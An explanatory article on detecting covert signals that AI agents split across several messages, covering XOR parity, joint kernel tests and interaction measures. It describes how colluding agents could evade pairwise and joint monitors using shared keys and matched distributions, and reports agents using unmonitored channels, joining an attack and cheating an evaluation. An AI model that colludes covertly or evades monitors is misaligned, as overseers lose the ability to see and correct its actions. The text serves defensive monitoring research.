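# Higher-Order Dependence and the Choice of Groups When Testing AI Agents' Messages for Covert Signals

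## A signal that no pair of messages shows

Higher-order dependence is statistical dependence among three or more variables that does not appear in any smaller set of them. Statisticians have long studied it, and it now matters in practice to people who oversee AI systems, because developers build applications from several instances of a language model, called agents, that send one another messages and make decisions together. Some of those messages might contain a covert signal, which is information the overseer is not supposed to notice. The hidden content is called the payload. If agents spread a signal over three or more messages, the whole group of messages can be strongly dependent even though an overseer who checks them one at a time and then in pairs finds nothing odd.

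The wider worry is secret collusion. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. It is secret when the agents communicate through hidden channels that look innocent, using steganography, which conceals one message inside another. Agents can learn to do this without being designed to deceive, if training toward a badly specified objective rewards coordination and penalizes getting caught.

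In the formal setting of Motwani and colleagues, a monitor can read every channel between n agents. Stronger monitors can also inspect the agents' internal states or insert messages, but the difficulty arises even when the monitor can only read. In each round, every agent sends one message. In the benchmark from *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), three to eight agents discuss a decision in public for four rounds, sending one message each per round, and then vote. A hidden subset of the agents pushes for an option that the evidence does not support.

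The monitor computes numbers or bits, called message features, from the text of each message so that it can analyze them statistically. A feature could be the message's length, or whether its first letter is in the first half of the alphabet. With one feature per message, a round becomes a row of n values. If the features don't capture whatever the agents are using to signal, no later analysis can recover it.

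One column of these rows shows how one agent behaves, which is not enough to detect collusion. Mohsin and Rahman note that every single message can look fine when only the overall pattern reveals the collusion. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, call the detection of collusion in an unknown subgroup "a joint inference task over multiple agents". Testing pairs of agents can help, because a sender's message ought to be related to what the receiver then writes, and n agents make only n(n−1)/2 pairs. But pairwise tests can miss some signals, as an example with three bits shows.

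### Three bits, four combinations

Suppose the monitor computes three bits, a, b and c, one from each of three agents' messages. In every round, a and b behave like independent flips of a fair coin. The third bit is c = a XOR b, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Because a and b determine c, only four triples occur, all equally likely.

| a, b, c | Probability | The same triple with 0 as +1 and 1 as −1 | Product of the three |
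|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 | +1, +1, +1 | +1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/4 | +1, −1, −1 | +1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1/4 | −1, +1, −1 | +1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/4 | −1, −1, +1 | +1 |

Each bit is 0 in two of the four rows and 1 in the other two. Each pair of bits takes all four possible combinations once. Down the table, the values are 00, 01, 10, 11 for a and b; 00, 01, 11, 10 for a and c; and 00, 11, 01, 10 for b and c. Any two agents' bits therefore look like flips of two unconnected fair coins, and a monitor that knows only a has an even chance of guessing c.

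The dependence appears only when all three bits are examined together. Three independent fair coins have eight possible outcomes, each with probability 1/8. Here four outcomes have probability 1/4 and the other four (001, 010, 100 and 111) never happen. Any two of the bits therefore determine the third. But the bits in each pair are independent, so collecting more rounds of pairwise data does not help.

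The right half of the table repeats the example in the form that statisticians tend to prefer, with 0 written as +1 and 1 as −1, which turns XOR into multiplication. *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions* (Sejdinovic, Gretton and Bergsma, 2013) uses this form. X and Y are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the third variable is their product XY. Each variable averages zero. The product of any two also averages zero, because it equals the third variable. For example, X times XY is X²Y, which is Y. The product of all three is X²Y², which is always 1.

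That last product is the group's parity, which is the XOR of its bits or, equivalently, the product of the bits written as +1 and −1. The parity bias, ε, is the average of the parity in +1/−1 form. It is 0 when the parity is equally likely to be +1 or −1, as it is for independent fair coins, and 1 in the table above. Real messages are unlikely to follow such a rule in every round. If the rule holds in a fraction p of rounds, ε = 2p − 1, so a rule that holds in three-quarters of rounds has a bias of 0.5.

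A weak bias is just as undetectable from pairs as a full one. Suppose breaches of the rule are spread evenly over all the bit patterns. Each of the four triples in the table then has probability (1 + ε)/8, and each of the other four has probability (1 − ε)/8. Any given pair of values, such as a = 0 and c = 1, occurs in one triple from each group, so its probability is (1 + ε)/8 + (1 − ε)/8 = 1/4 whatever ε is.

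Sejdinovic and colleagues also give an everyday example of a three-way relation, in which coffee becomes sweet only if someone both adds sugar and stirs it. Suppose that people add sugar to half of their cups and stir half, independently. A quarter of all cups are then sweet, but half of the sugared cups are, so a check of sugar against sweetness finds the dependence. Pairwise checks can therefore detect some three-way relations, though they miss parity.

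Nothing in the argument depends on there being three agents. Take a group of k, let k − 1 of the bits be separate fair coins, and let the last be the XOR of the others, so that the number of ones in the group is always even. Now cover up any one agent. Whatever pattern the remaining k − 1 bits form, exactly one value of the covered bit makes the count of ones even. Every pattern of k − 1 bits is therefore equally likely, as it would be with separate coins. With a weaker bias, and the bits written as +1 and −1, the probability of a full pattern is

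P(x₁, …, x_k) = (1 + ε · x₁x₂⋯x_k) / 2^k.

Summing the probabilities over the two values of any single bit cancels the ε term. In a group of ten agents, any nine bits therefore have the same distribution as nine independent fair coin flips, even when they determine the tenth exactly.

### Pairwise, k-wise and mutual independence

Two variables are independent when the probability of any combination of their values is the product of the separate probabilities, so knowing one doesn't change the odds of the other. For more than two variables, "independent" can mean several things, and the variables in the XOR example are independent in some of these senses but not in others.

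Variables are pairwise independent when every two of them are independent. The bits a, b and c above are an example.

Random variables are k-wise independent when every k of them are independent of one another. Pairwise independence is the case k = 2. If four bits are random except that they always contain an even number of ones, any three of them behave like independent coin flips. The four bits are therefore 3-wise independent, and the rule can be detected only by looking at all four together.

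Random variables are mutually independent when the probability of every combination of their values is the product of the separate probabilities. If each of n agents flips its own coin and ignores the others, the n bits are mutually independent. Mutual independence guarantees independence in every smaller set, but the converse is false. The extreme case is a group of size k with a parity bias, whose bits are (k − 1)-wise independent but not mutually independent.

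Variables can fail to be mutually independent without having any higher-order dependence. If a and b are always the same coin flip and c is a separate flip, the three are not mutually independent, but all the dependence is between a and b. Sejdinovic and colleagues built a separate test for three-variable interaction partly for this reason.

### Tests, false alarms and power

A monitor sees only a limited number of rounds, not the probabilities in the table, and has to decide whether their pattern is due to more than chance. A hypothesis test is a rule for making that decision. It starts from a null hypothesis, which describes how the data would be distributed if there were nothing to detect. Here, that is the honest baseline, the joint distribution of messages when no agent sends a covert signal. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) treats detection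 as a hypothesis test, with an innocent distribution of messages under the null hypothesis and a different one under collusion.

The monitor computes a score from the data and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The test's false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when there is no covert signal, and its power is the probability of an alarm when there is one. Rose and colleagues use the textbook terms, calling a false alarm a type-I error and a missed signal a type-II error. In these terms, a test has level α if its false-alarm rate is at most α.

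A joint test uses the messages of a whole candidate group at once. For the three agents above, suppose the honest baseline is three independent fair coins. This assumption makes the monitor's task easier, since honest agents who discuss the same subject will rarely match that baseline. Over 20 rounds, the monitor counts how often the number of ones is even and raises an alarm if the count is 15 or more. Fair coins reach that threshold about 2.1% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. The test detects a parity bias of 0.5 about 62% of the time and a bias of 0.2 about 13% of the time.

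If a false-alarm rate of 2.1% is too high, the monitor can raise the threshold from 15 to 17. With the same number of rounds, this lowers the false-alarm rate to about 0.13%, but it also lowers the power against a bias of 0.5 from 62% to about 23%. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that there is no signal, because even at a threshold of 15 the test misses a bias of 0.2 about seven times in eight.

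If the monitor can read only two of the three agents' messages, the bits it reads have the same distribution with the signal as without it. Any test of those bits, over any number of rounds, therefore raises an alarm equally often in both cases. The test's power equals its false-alarm rate, so it is no better than raising alarms at random at the same rate.

A detector's power means little without its false-alarm rate, and vice versa. Rose and colleagues built a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and tips off a teammate through ordinary table talk, using a code the two devise beforehand. Carissa Cullen, a member of the team, reports in Oxford Engineering's September 2026 news item *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* that Claude Sonnet 5, when told to look for suspicious behaviour, marked every run as collusion. Its power and false-alarm rate were therefore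 both 100%, so its verdicts were useless for telling colluding runs from honest ones.

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports both missed covert codes and false alarms in one market simulation. A monitor that read only the speaker's messages answered "no" in all 50 markets, including those where a covert code was in use. A monitor that read every seller's messages flagged 9 of the 10 markets that had no collusion. This second monitor had the joint messages but no threshold based on what honest sellers write.

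Mohsin and Rahman avoid this problem by first fixing the false-alarm rate, usually at one alarm per hundred honest episodes, and then measuring how many collusion attempts the monitor catches. One of their monitors uses a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They trained the probe on agents' own decisions about whether to collude, and the monitor catches 45% of attempts at that false-alarm rate.

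### What detectors check, and what agents have done

Several recent methods for finding coordinated agents examine them in pairs. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, compute the mutual information between the internal states of every two agents, which measures how much knowing one state reduces uncertainty about the other, and then look for the easiest place to cut the resulting network. They acknowledge that different patterns of higher-order dependence can produce similar pairwise networks. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, score each pair by the concepts its members share more with each other than with outsiders, and treat the highest-scoring pair as the suspects. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) limits some of its measures to pairs because of a shortage of data, and describes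 these as "bound to miss synergy of a higher order". Synergy is dependence that appears only when the variables are taken together.

How much such methods miss depends on the data and on which variables they pair up. In *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026), pairwise models systematically underestimated synergy when fitted to simulated data from models with interactions among three or more variables. This finding concerns statistical models in general, and applying it to agents' messages requires an assumption that nobody has tested. Berg and colleagues and Molinari and Bettineschi compare internal states, and a parity hidden in message features may not be hidden in those states.

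Testing larger groups of messages jointly can detect a signal that no pair shows, but there are far more triples than pairs to test, and even a joint test of the whole group misses some signals.

Three searches of preprints and two of the news found no reported case of deployed AI agents splitting a signal by XOR. The XOR example proves that pairwise monitoring cannot rule out such a signal, but it is not evidence of how often agents send one, or whether they ever have.

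The incidents on record look quite different. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another, found an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it. Around 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The quoted messages are in recognisable English, abbreviated and joined with underscores. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki, September 2026) reports about 18,000 posts on the public internet, many of them on a small volunteer wiki, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's shared answers and ways around their restrictions. Molinari and Bettineschi cite a third case, in which 100 agents at Google DeepMind coordinated around an exploit to cheat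 on an evaluation, and they point out that both this case and the July one ran over unmonitored channels. Tests for hidden dependence in monitored messages would not have helped an overseer in those two cases, who needed to find the channel.

Covert codes inside monitored messages occur in the laboratory, mostly because researchers set them up. The codes in the blackjack game and the simulated market each link two agents. The closest example of something split across more agents is an attack rather than a signal. Mohsin and Rahman cite a 2026 experiment in which Makins and colleagues divided an attack among several model instances. The attack got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together.

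## What a joint test can and cannot see

Testing the whole group can reveal a signal hidden from every pair of messages, as in the XOR example, only if the group's joint distribution differs from the honest baseline. Agents can split a signal over three messages without creating any such difference. Even with a payload of one bit per round, whether a joint test can detect the signal depends on how the bit varies and on what else the monitor records.

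### One payload bit, three cases

Suppose three agents convey one payload bit, m, in each round. As in the earlier example, the message bits a and b are fair coin flips, but c is now chosen so that the group's parity, a XOR b XOR c, equals m. The honest baseline is still three independent fair coin flips.

If m is 0 in every round, only the four triples from the earlier XOR table occur, and the parity bias is 1. A payload that varies but favours one value produces a weaker bias. For example, if m is a warning flag that is 0 in 70% of rounds, the parity bias is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. The 20-round test from the previous section, with its threshold of 15, detects this bias about 42% of the time.

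| Payload | Each triple with an even number of ones | Each triple with an odd number of ones | Parity bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in every round | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 in 70% of rounds | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.4 |
| 0 in 50% of rounds | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

In the last row, each even triple has probability 1/4 when m is 0, and each odd triple has that probability when m is 1. A monitor that can't see m observes the average of the two distributions, which gives all eight triples probability 1/8, just as three independent fair coins would. If the payload bits are also independent from round to round, no test on the three messages can do better than raising alarms at random, however many rounds it uses. Encrypted or well-compressed data look very much like fair coin flips, so this case is not unusual.

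Cryptographers call this arrangement secret sharing. In Shamir's (1979) (k, n) threshold scheme, any k of n pieces determine a secret, while k − 1 pieces leave all its possible values equally likely. The three XOR bits are the case k = n = 3. The scheme protects the secret from people who hold fewer than k pieces. A monitor that reads every message holds all the pieces and can compute the payload exactly, but it has no way to identify the result as a payload.

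Suppose the monitor also records an outcome bit y that the payload influences, such as whether the group votes for a particular option, and that y equals m in three-quarters of rounds. Because a XOR b XOR c is m, the XOR of all four bits is 0 in exactly those rounds, which gives the four bits a parity bias of 0.5. If honest votes are independent of the parity of the three message bits, the 20-round test applies unchanged to the four variables, with the same 62% power.

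Any three of the four bits remain independent of one another. The three message bits are jointly uniform, and any two of them carry no information about m, and so none about y. A monitor that compares the vote with one or two messages at a time therefore finds nothing. When m is a fair coin, the size of the four-way bias is how much the payload changes the probability of a yes vote. If the group votes yes in 60% of rounds when m is yes and in 50% when m is no, the bias is 0.1.

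A monitor should therefore include outcomes among the variables it tests. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason to expect outcomes to help. Agents hide content to achieve something, so the content's value must eventually appear in what the receiver does. A monitor may still miss it, because the receiver might act weeks later or in a system whose logs the monitor doesn't have.

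Denamganaï's simulated market contains a simple version of the vote example. A script generated one seller's messages in the same way whether or not a code linked it to a partner, so the messages had the same distribution in both conditions and no one could have told the conditions apart from those messages alone. The partner's prices did reveal the code. In a condition where the seller also stated an intention in plain words, sometimes contradicting the code, the partner still cut its price 51.5 percentage points more often after the code for "lower" than after the code for "hold" (95% interval 29 to 74). This result shows a dependence between one message and one action, while the four-way version rests on the arithmetic above.

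### Equal distributions, whatever leaks

The fair-coin payload is an instance of a more general limit. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) studies a sender with access to private information, such as a personal assistant that can open a user's health records and delegates routine tasks to an agent in the cloud. A passive monitor reads every message and sees what the receiver does with it. The assumptions favor the monitor, which knows how an honest sender would behave, which attacks to suspect, and the exact distribution of the messages, so it has no sampling error. It doesn't know which private record lay behind each message.

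They prove that if the deployed sender's messages have the same distribution as an honest sender's, every test on the messages and the receiver's actions is equally likely to raise an alarm for either sender. They factor the probability of a message together with an action into the probability of the message times the probability that the receiver answers it with that action. The first factor is the same for both senders by assumption, and the second is the same because the receiver is the same. The proof doesn't require the "message" to come from one agent, so the result also covers a whole group's messages in a round.

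Unless the private information or the message never changes, the message distribution doesn't determine how much private information leaks. The amount can be anything from zero up to a maximum that depends on how varied the private information and the messages are. In one construction by Pandey and colleagues, two senders route incident reports without error and look identical to the monitor, but one sender's messages reveal four bits about its private state and the other's reveal five. The monitor still can't tell them apart when it is given the correct route for every report.

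Recording an outcome brought the dependence back in the vote example because the receivers behaved differently. Colluding voters follow the parity of the three messages, which honest voters ignore, so the response to a given set of messages changes, and the test detects that change. Recording the outcome would add nothing if it came from a program that applied one fixed rule to the messages, whether or not the sender was honest. An outcome can also help by revealing the private fact. In the construction with the two senders, a monitor that learns the true private bit along with one message can tell which sender wrote the message with 75% accuracy, if both senders were equally likely beforehand.

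The distributions must also match over the entire record. Pandey and colleagues give a small example with one message bit in each of two rounds. Under the honest baseline, the two bits are independent fair coin flips. Under the alternative, the first bit is a fair coin flip and the second repeats it. Each round on its own matches the baseline. But the two bits agree half the time under the baseline and always under the alternative, so a monitor that looks at both rounds together can tell the cases apart. Over ten such pairs of rounds, bits from the honest baseline would agree in every pair with probability 1/1024.

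So a monitor that treats rounds as interchangeable repetitions can miss a signal that depends on how the rounds relate to each other. Comparing rounds can also reveal some fair-coin payloads that are undetectable within a single round. Suppose the three agents send the same fair-coin payload in two successive rounds. Each round's three bits are jointly uniform, but both parities equal m, so the XOR of all six bits is always 0. Any five of the six still look like independent fair coins. A one-off disclosure has no such repetition, but a payload about something lasting, such as a diagnosis in a patient's file, tends to repeat if agents keep sending it. Pandey and colleagues point out that a monitor that knows how to decode such a payload would notice the repetition within a few rounds.

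Their experiment measures the difference between a near match and an exact one. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, routed synthetic incident reports while its messages leaked a private bit. A decoder recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds, and routing accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.90% with the honest sender to 98.60%. They scored monitors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen covert message gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

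| Monitor | Covert sender that slightly changes the message distribution | Covert sender that preserves it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic checks of layout, characters and how predictable the text is, one message | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.49 to 0.50 |
| Monitor that knows the first sender's rule, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| The same monitor, 16 messages together | 0.972 | 0.540 |

The preserving sender still communicated the bit in 97.7% of rounds. The 0.972 should be treated with some caution because it is based on 64 collections of messages of each kind. At the preset threshold, the monitor caught 36 of the 64 covert collections and raised one false alarm. It also had information that a real monitor would lack, including the sender's exact rule and the probability of each text under every possible private record. The generic monitors, which are closer to what an overseer might run today, were useless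 against both senders.

### Cachin's measure and the evidence in each round

Between an exact match and an obvious mismatch lie all the signals that a patient monitor could catch. Christian Cachin proposed a measure of how detectable a hidden message is in 1998. As *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates it, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of innocent messages and the distribution of messages that carry a payload:

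D = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) ).

Here x runs over all possible messages, P(x) is the probability of x under the honest baseline, and Q(x) is its probability when agents send a covert signal. Each term measures how much more likely honest agents are to produce x than colluding agents are, weighted by P(x). The sum is zero only if P and Q are identical, which is what "perfectly secure" means in this literature.

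For a group of k agents whose only irregularity is a parity bias ε, measured against honest fair coins, the formula reduces to

D = −½ · log₂(1 − ε²),

which is about 0.21 bits per round for a bias of 0.5 and about 0.03 bits for a bias of 0.2. The group size k has dropped out. To a monitor that is testing the right agents, a parity spread over ten messages is exactly as visible as one spread over three. A large group protects a signal by making the right set of agents harder to find.

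Divergence adds up over independent rounds, so T rounds provide T · D bits, and this total limits every possible test. If α is the false-alarm rate and β the probability of missing the signal, then

α · log₂( α / (1 − β) ) + (1 − α) · log₂( (1 − α) / β ) ≤ T · D.

For a false-alarm rate of 1% and a power of 90%, the left side is 3.2 bits. No test can achieve these rates in fewer than 16 rounds when the bias is 0.5, or in fewer than 109 when it is 0.2. A test that counts the rounds with an even number of ones needs about three times as many. For small biases, D is roughly proportional to ε², so halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed.

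Pandey and colleagues use a closely related measure, the χ² divergence per round, c, which equals ε² for a parity bias. They show that after T independent rounds, the largest possible gap between power and false-alarm rate lies between 1 − e^(−Tc/12) and ½ · √(e^(Tc) − 1). The monitor therefore needs on the order of 1/c rounds to detect the signal. This number grows as the signal gets fainter but is finite whenever c is above zero. If c is zero, the gap is zero after any number of rounds.

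All of this assumes that P is known. Anwar and colleagues doubt that anyone can know it for language models, because collecting a sample of innocent text requires separating it from covert text, which is the problem the monitor is meant to solve. If the monitor's P is slightly wrong, evidence also accumulates against honest agents over the rounds.

### What perfect concealment demands of the agents

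Colluding agents can defeat every test by exactly matching the joint distribution of honest messages, but joint testing is still useful because this is hard to do. Three jointly uniform bits hide a fair-coin payload only if honest agents' bits are also jointly uniform. Suppose two honest agents' bits agree 60% of the time because both agents are discussing the same report. If two colluding agents' bits agree only half the time, their bits show too little dependence, and even a test of that pair alone can detect the difference. To stay hidden, colluding agents must reproduce the dependence among honest messages, both within and between rounds, while also conveying the payload.

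However, the match only has to hold for the features that the monitor computes, not for the full text. This is easier to achieve if the agents know or guess what those features are.

A covert signal is even harder to hide from a monitor that records outcomes. In the vote example, the agents would need a fresh secret random bit in each round that they know and the monitor does not. Combining that bit with the payload makes the parity of the messages unrelated to the vote, so the four-way dependence disappears. Pandey and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their sender, showing that with a fresh shared key bit for every message, even a monitor that knows the true private state behind each message finds nothing unusual. The remaining passive tests cannot detect such a signal, though Denamganaï's approach of rewording a message and watching who reacts might.

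Motwani and colleagues list what agents need to hide a message so that no statistical test can detect it. The agents must agree on how to encode and decode the message and on the model's randomness setting for generating text, and they must share secret random bits, each used only once. They must also be able to store those bits and simulate their own output probabilities. Cruder methods, which alter an existing text, require agreement only on encoding and decoding, but they don't guarantee that the message is undetectable.

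It would be unwise to rely on agents being unable to hide signals. Rippin (2026) concludes in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that the main barrier for frontier agents has moved from understanding and implementing sophisticated schemes to agreeing on one. Agents with no prior arrangement often picked the same broad family of schemes but had limited success matching exactly on the first attempt. On this account, the risk is greatest where agents share files, interact repeatedly or can use tools to search for a common scheme, and an overseer can at least look for those conditions.

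Joint tests can still detect covert signals when the payload favours one value or repeats, when agents coordinate without a fresh key while the monitor logs their votes or prices, or when agents imitate honest messages imperfectly. How much covert signalling in practice fits these cases is unknown.

When a joint test can't detect a signal, an overseer can restrict the messages instead. Pandey and colleagues replaced each message with one of 17 fixed strings (the 16 valid routes and a rejection). Every routing decision stayed the same, but the decoder's accuracy at recovering the private bit fell from 100% to 49.95%, which is about chance. Their bound on what can still leak depends only on how often the sender gets the route wrong, and it holds even if sender and receiver share a key. The method works because the receiver needs only the route. Agents that have to argue a case to one another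 in free text can't use it.

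## Measuring dependence that belongs to a whole group

A monitor that tests a group's messages together has to turn many rounds of behaviour into one score. The most obvious scores rise whenever any messages in the group depend on each other, including when two agents are discussing the same report. To detect a signal split across the whole group, the monitor needs a score that stays at zero when a smaller group accounts for all the dependence.

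### Four scores for the same three bits

Several of the common scores start from entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a variable is:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) · log₂ P(x).

Total correlation is the sum of the members' separate entropies minus the entropy of the group as a whole. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits. In the XOR triple, each member has an entropy of 1 bit and the group has four equally likely values, so the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

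Total correlation is zero only when the variables are mutually independent, so with enough data it detects any dependence. But it doesn't show which variables the dependence involves. In the earlier example where a and b are always the same coin flip and c is a separate one, the individual entropies still add up to 3 bits and the group's entropy is still 2 bits. The total correlation is again 1 bit, although all the dependence is between a and b.

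Interaction information does better with three variables. It is the change in the dependence between two of them when the third becomes known:

I(a; b | c) − I(a; b),

where I(a; b) is the mutual information between a and b, and the bar means "given c". In the XOR triple, a and b share nothing until c is known, and then each determines the other, so the result is 1 − 0 = +1 bit. For the copied pair it is 1 − 1 = 0. If all three bits are copies of one coin flip, it is 0 − 1 = −1, because once c is known, a and b have nothing left to share. Some authors subtract in the opposite order, which reverses every sign, so a reported value means little without its convention.

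The interaction information can also be 0 because positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose the monitor computes two bits from each message in a group of three. The first bits form an XOR triple, and the second bits are all copies of one coin flip. The XOR contributes +1 and the copies contribute −1, so the interaction information is 0 even though the group contains a perfect three-way dependence.

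Partial information decomposition separates the two contributions. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe it for two sources and a target. It divides the information that the sources jointly carry about the target into four parts: redundant information, which both sources carry; unique information from the first source; unique information from the second; and synergistic information, which neither source carries alone. If a and b are the sources and c is the target, a and b together determine c, so they jointly carry 1 bit about it. Neither a nor b alone carries any information about c, so the redundant and unique parts are zero and the synergy is 1 bit.

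For most other data, the answer depends on how one of the four parts is defined, because the ordinary mutual informations supply only three equations. A common definition sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two sources' separate contributions. It can produce a positive synergy value even when there is no synergy. Suppose the sources are two unrelated coin flips and the target is a log entry that lists both. Each source contributes 1 bit and the total is 2. Under this definition, 1 bit is redundant, neither source has unique information, and the remaining bit must be synergy, although the log entry only copies the two flips.

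Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that this definition may not suit variables that aren't normally distributed, and that some requirements behind the rival definitions contradict one another. The number of parts grows so fast that the full decomposition is intractable for six or more variables. Researchers therefore usually compute it for pairs or triples of sources, as *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* did for groups of ten agents.

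The parity average is the simplest of the four scores. It is 1 for the XOR triple. It is 0 for the copied pair, because the product of the three bits is a · a · c = c, which averages 0. The table also includes a noisy version of the XOR rule. The first three scores are in bits.

| Three bits | Total correlation | Interaction information | Synergy of a and b about c | Parity average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
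| c = a XOR b | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same rule, in three-quarters of rounds | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| a and b identical, c separate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three identical | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Bits in real messages are rarely +1 and -1 equally often, so a monitor needs to correct the parity average before using it. If three independent bits are each +1 in 75% of rounds, each averages 0.5 and their product averages 0.125 instead of 0. Subtracting each bit's average before multiplying removes this effect.

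### Kernel tests, step by step

Kernel tests can handle the many message features that aren't bits, such as a message's length or its embedding, which is a language model's representation of the text as a list of hundreds of numbers. A kernel is a formula for how similar two values are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − x′)² / 2σ²), is 1 for identical values and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth σ. For discrete data, *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* (Pfister, Bühlmann and colleagues, 2016) uses a kernel that is 1 if the values are equal and 0 if they are not.

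Their test is called dHSIC, for "d-variable Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion". Its null hypothesis is mutual independence, which they also call joint independence. A monitor would run it on T rounds of messages from a candidate group as follows.

1. For each agent, fill in a table with T rows and T columns. The entry in row s and column t is the similarity between that agent's messages in rounds s and t.
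2. Multiply the agents' tables together, entry by entry, and average the result. Call this A. An entry of the product is large only if every agent's message in round s resembles its own message in round t.
3. Work out what to expect from unconnected agents. Multiply the overall averages of the separate tables to get B. Then, for each round, multiply the agents' row averages, and average these products over all rounds to get C. The score is A + B − 2C.
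4. Shuffle the order of each agent's rounds separately, which keeps every agent's messages but breaks the links between agents. Recompute the score. Repeat this between 99 and 999 times, and raise an alarm if the real score is among the highest 5%.

The kernel represents each probability distribution as a point in a high-dimensional space. The score estimates the squared distance between the point for the group's actual distribution and the point for a group with the same individual behaviour but no dependence. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, different distributions always have different points, so the true distance is zero only under mutual independence.

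For the XOR triple, with the equality kernel and unlimited data, A is the probability that two random rounds have the same triple, which is 1/4. B and C are both 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The score is 1/4 + 1/8 − 2/8 = 1/8. The copied pair with a separate third coin also has four equally likely triples, so its score is also 1/8. Like total correlation, dHSIC therefore can't distinguish these two cases.

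The Lancaster interaction isolates the three-way part by subtracting everything that a pair and a separate third variable could explain:

ΔP = P(a, b, c) − P(a)P(b, c) − P(b)P(a, c) − P(c)P(a, b) + 2P(a)P(b)P(c).

If any one variable is independent of the other two taken together, this sum is zero for every combination of values. For the triple 0, 0, 0 under the XOR rule, the sum is 1/4 − 1/8 − 1/8 − 1/8 + 1/4 = 1/8. For the copied pair, P(a, b) is 1/2 instead of 1/4, and the sum becomes 1/4 − 1/8 − 1/8 − 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.

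Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that the monitor only has to centre each agent's table before multiplying. To centre a table, the monitor subtracts each entry's row average and column average from it, then adds back the table's overall average. The average of the product is then the Lancaster score. For fair bits and the equality kernel, the score is ε²/8, where ε is the parity average. Centring the tables is the same correction as subtracting each bit's average.

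The null hypothesis is now that at least one agent is independent of the other two. The monitor tests each agent in turn by shuffling its rounds against the other two agents' rounds, and raises an alarm only if it rejects independence for all three. Rubenstein, Chwialkowski and Gretton (2016), in *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes*, point out that each test can use the full 5% false-alarm rate. If an agent is independent of the other two, its test wrongly rejects independence at most 5% of the time, so the monitor raises a false alarm at most that often.

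A Lancaster score of zero doesn't prove that the distribution splits into independent parts. Sejdinovic and colleagues give an example in which the triples 000 and 111 each have probability 0.2 and the other six each have probability 0.1. No bit is independent of the other two, yet the Lancaster interaction is zero everywhere. Pairwise tests would detect the dependence, because any two of the bits agree in 60% of rounds. A monitor should therefore run both kinds of test.

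### Four or more agents

Lancaster's subtraction stops working at four variables. Suppose agents 1 and 2 always send the same coin flip, a, and agents 3 and 4 always send another, c, as they might if the four were having two separate conversations. The two pairs are independent, but the product of all four bits is a² · c², which is 1 in every round. The parity average is therefore 1, and the Lancaster score, which is the parity average in another form, is as high as for a true four-way parity.

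Liu, Peach and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction Measures, Partition Lattices and Kernel Tests for High-Order Interactions*, trace the failure to terms missing from Lancaster's formula. The formula subtracts only divisions of the group in which at most one block has more than one member, so it omits the division into two separate pairs. Liu and colleagues prove that the score is still zero if the group's distribution splits in a way that leaves at least one agent on its own.

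Streitberg's 1990 interaction measure is a sum over every partition of the group, meaning every way of dividing it into blocks so that each member belongs to exactly one. Three variables have 5 partitions: all together, one of three pairs with the third variable alone, or all separate. Four variables have 15, five have 52, six have 203 and eight have 4,140. A partition with b blocks has weight (b − 1)! and a sign that alternates as b grows. The sum is zero whenever the distribution splits into independent blocks.

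Centring removes every partition in which some variable stands alone, which reduces 15 terms to 4, 52 to 11, and 203 to 41. For four fair bits written as +1 and −1, with E standing for the average, the remaining terms are

E[abcd] − E[ab]·E[cd] − E[ac]·E[bd] − E[ad]·E[bc].

The two separate conversations give 1 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 0, as they should. A true four-way parity gives 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 1.

| Four bits | Total correlation | Interaction information | Parity average | Streitberg's correction of the parity average |
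|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way parity | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All four identical | 3 | +1 | 1 | −2 |

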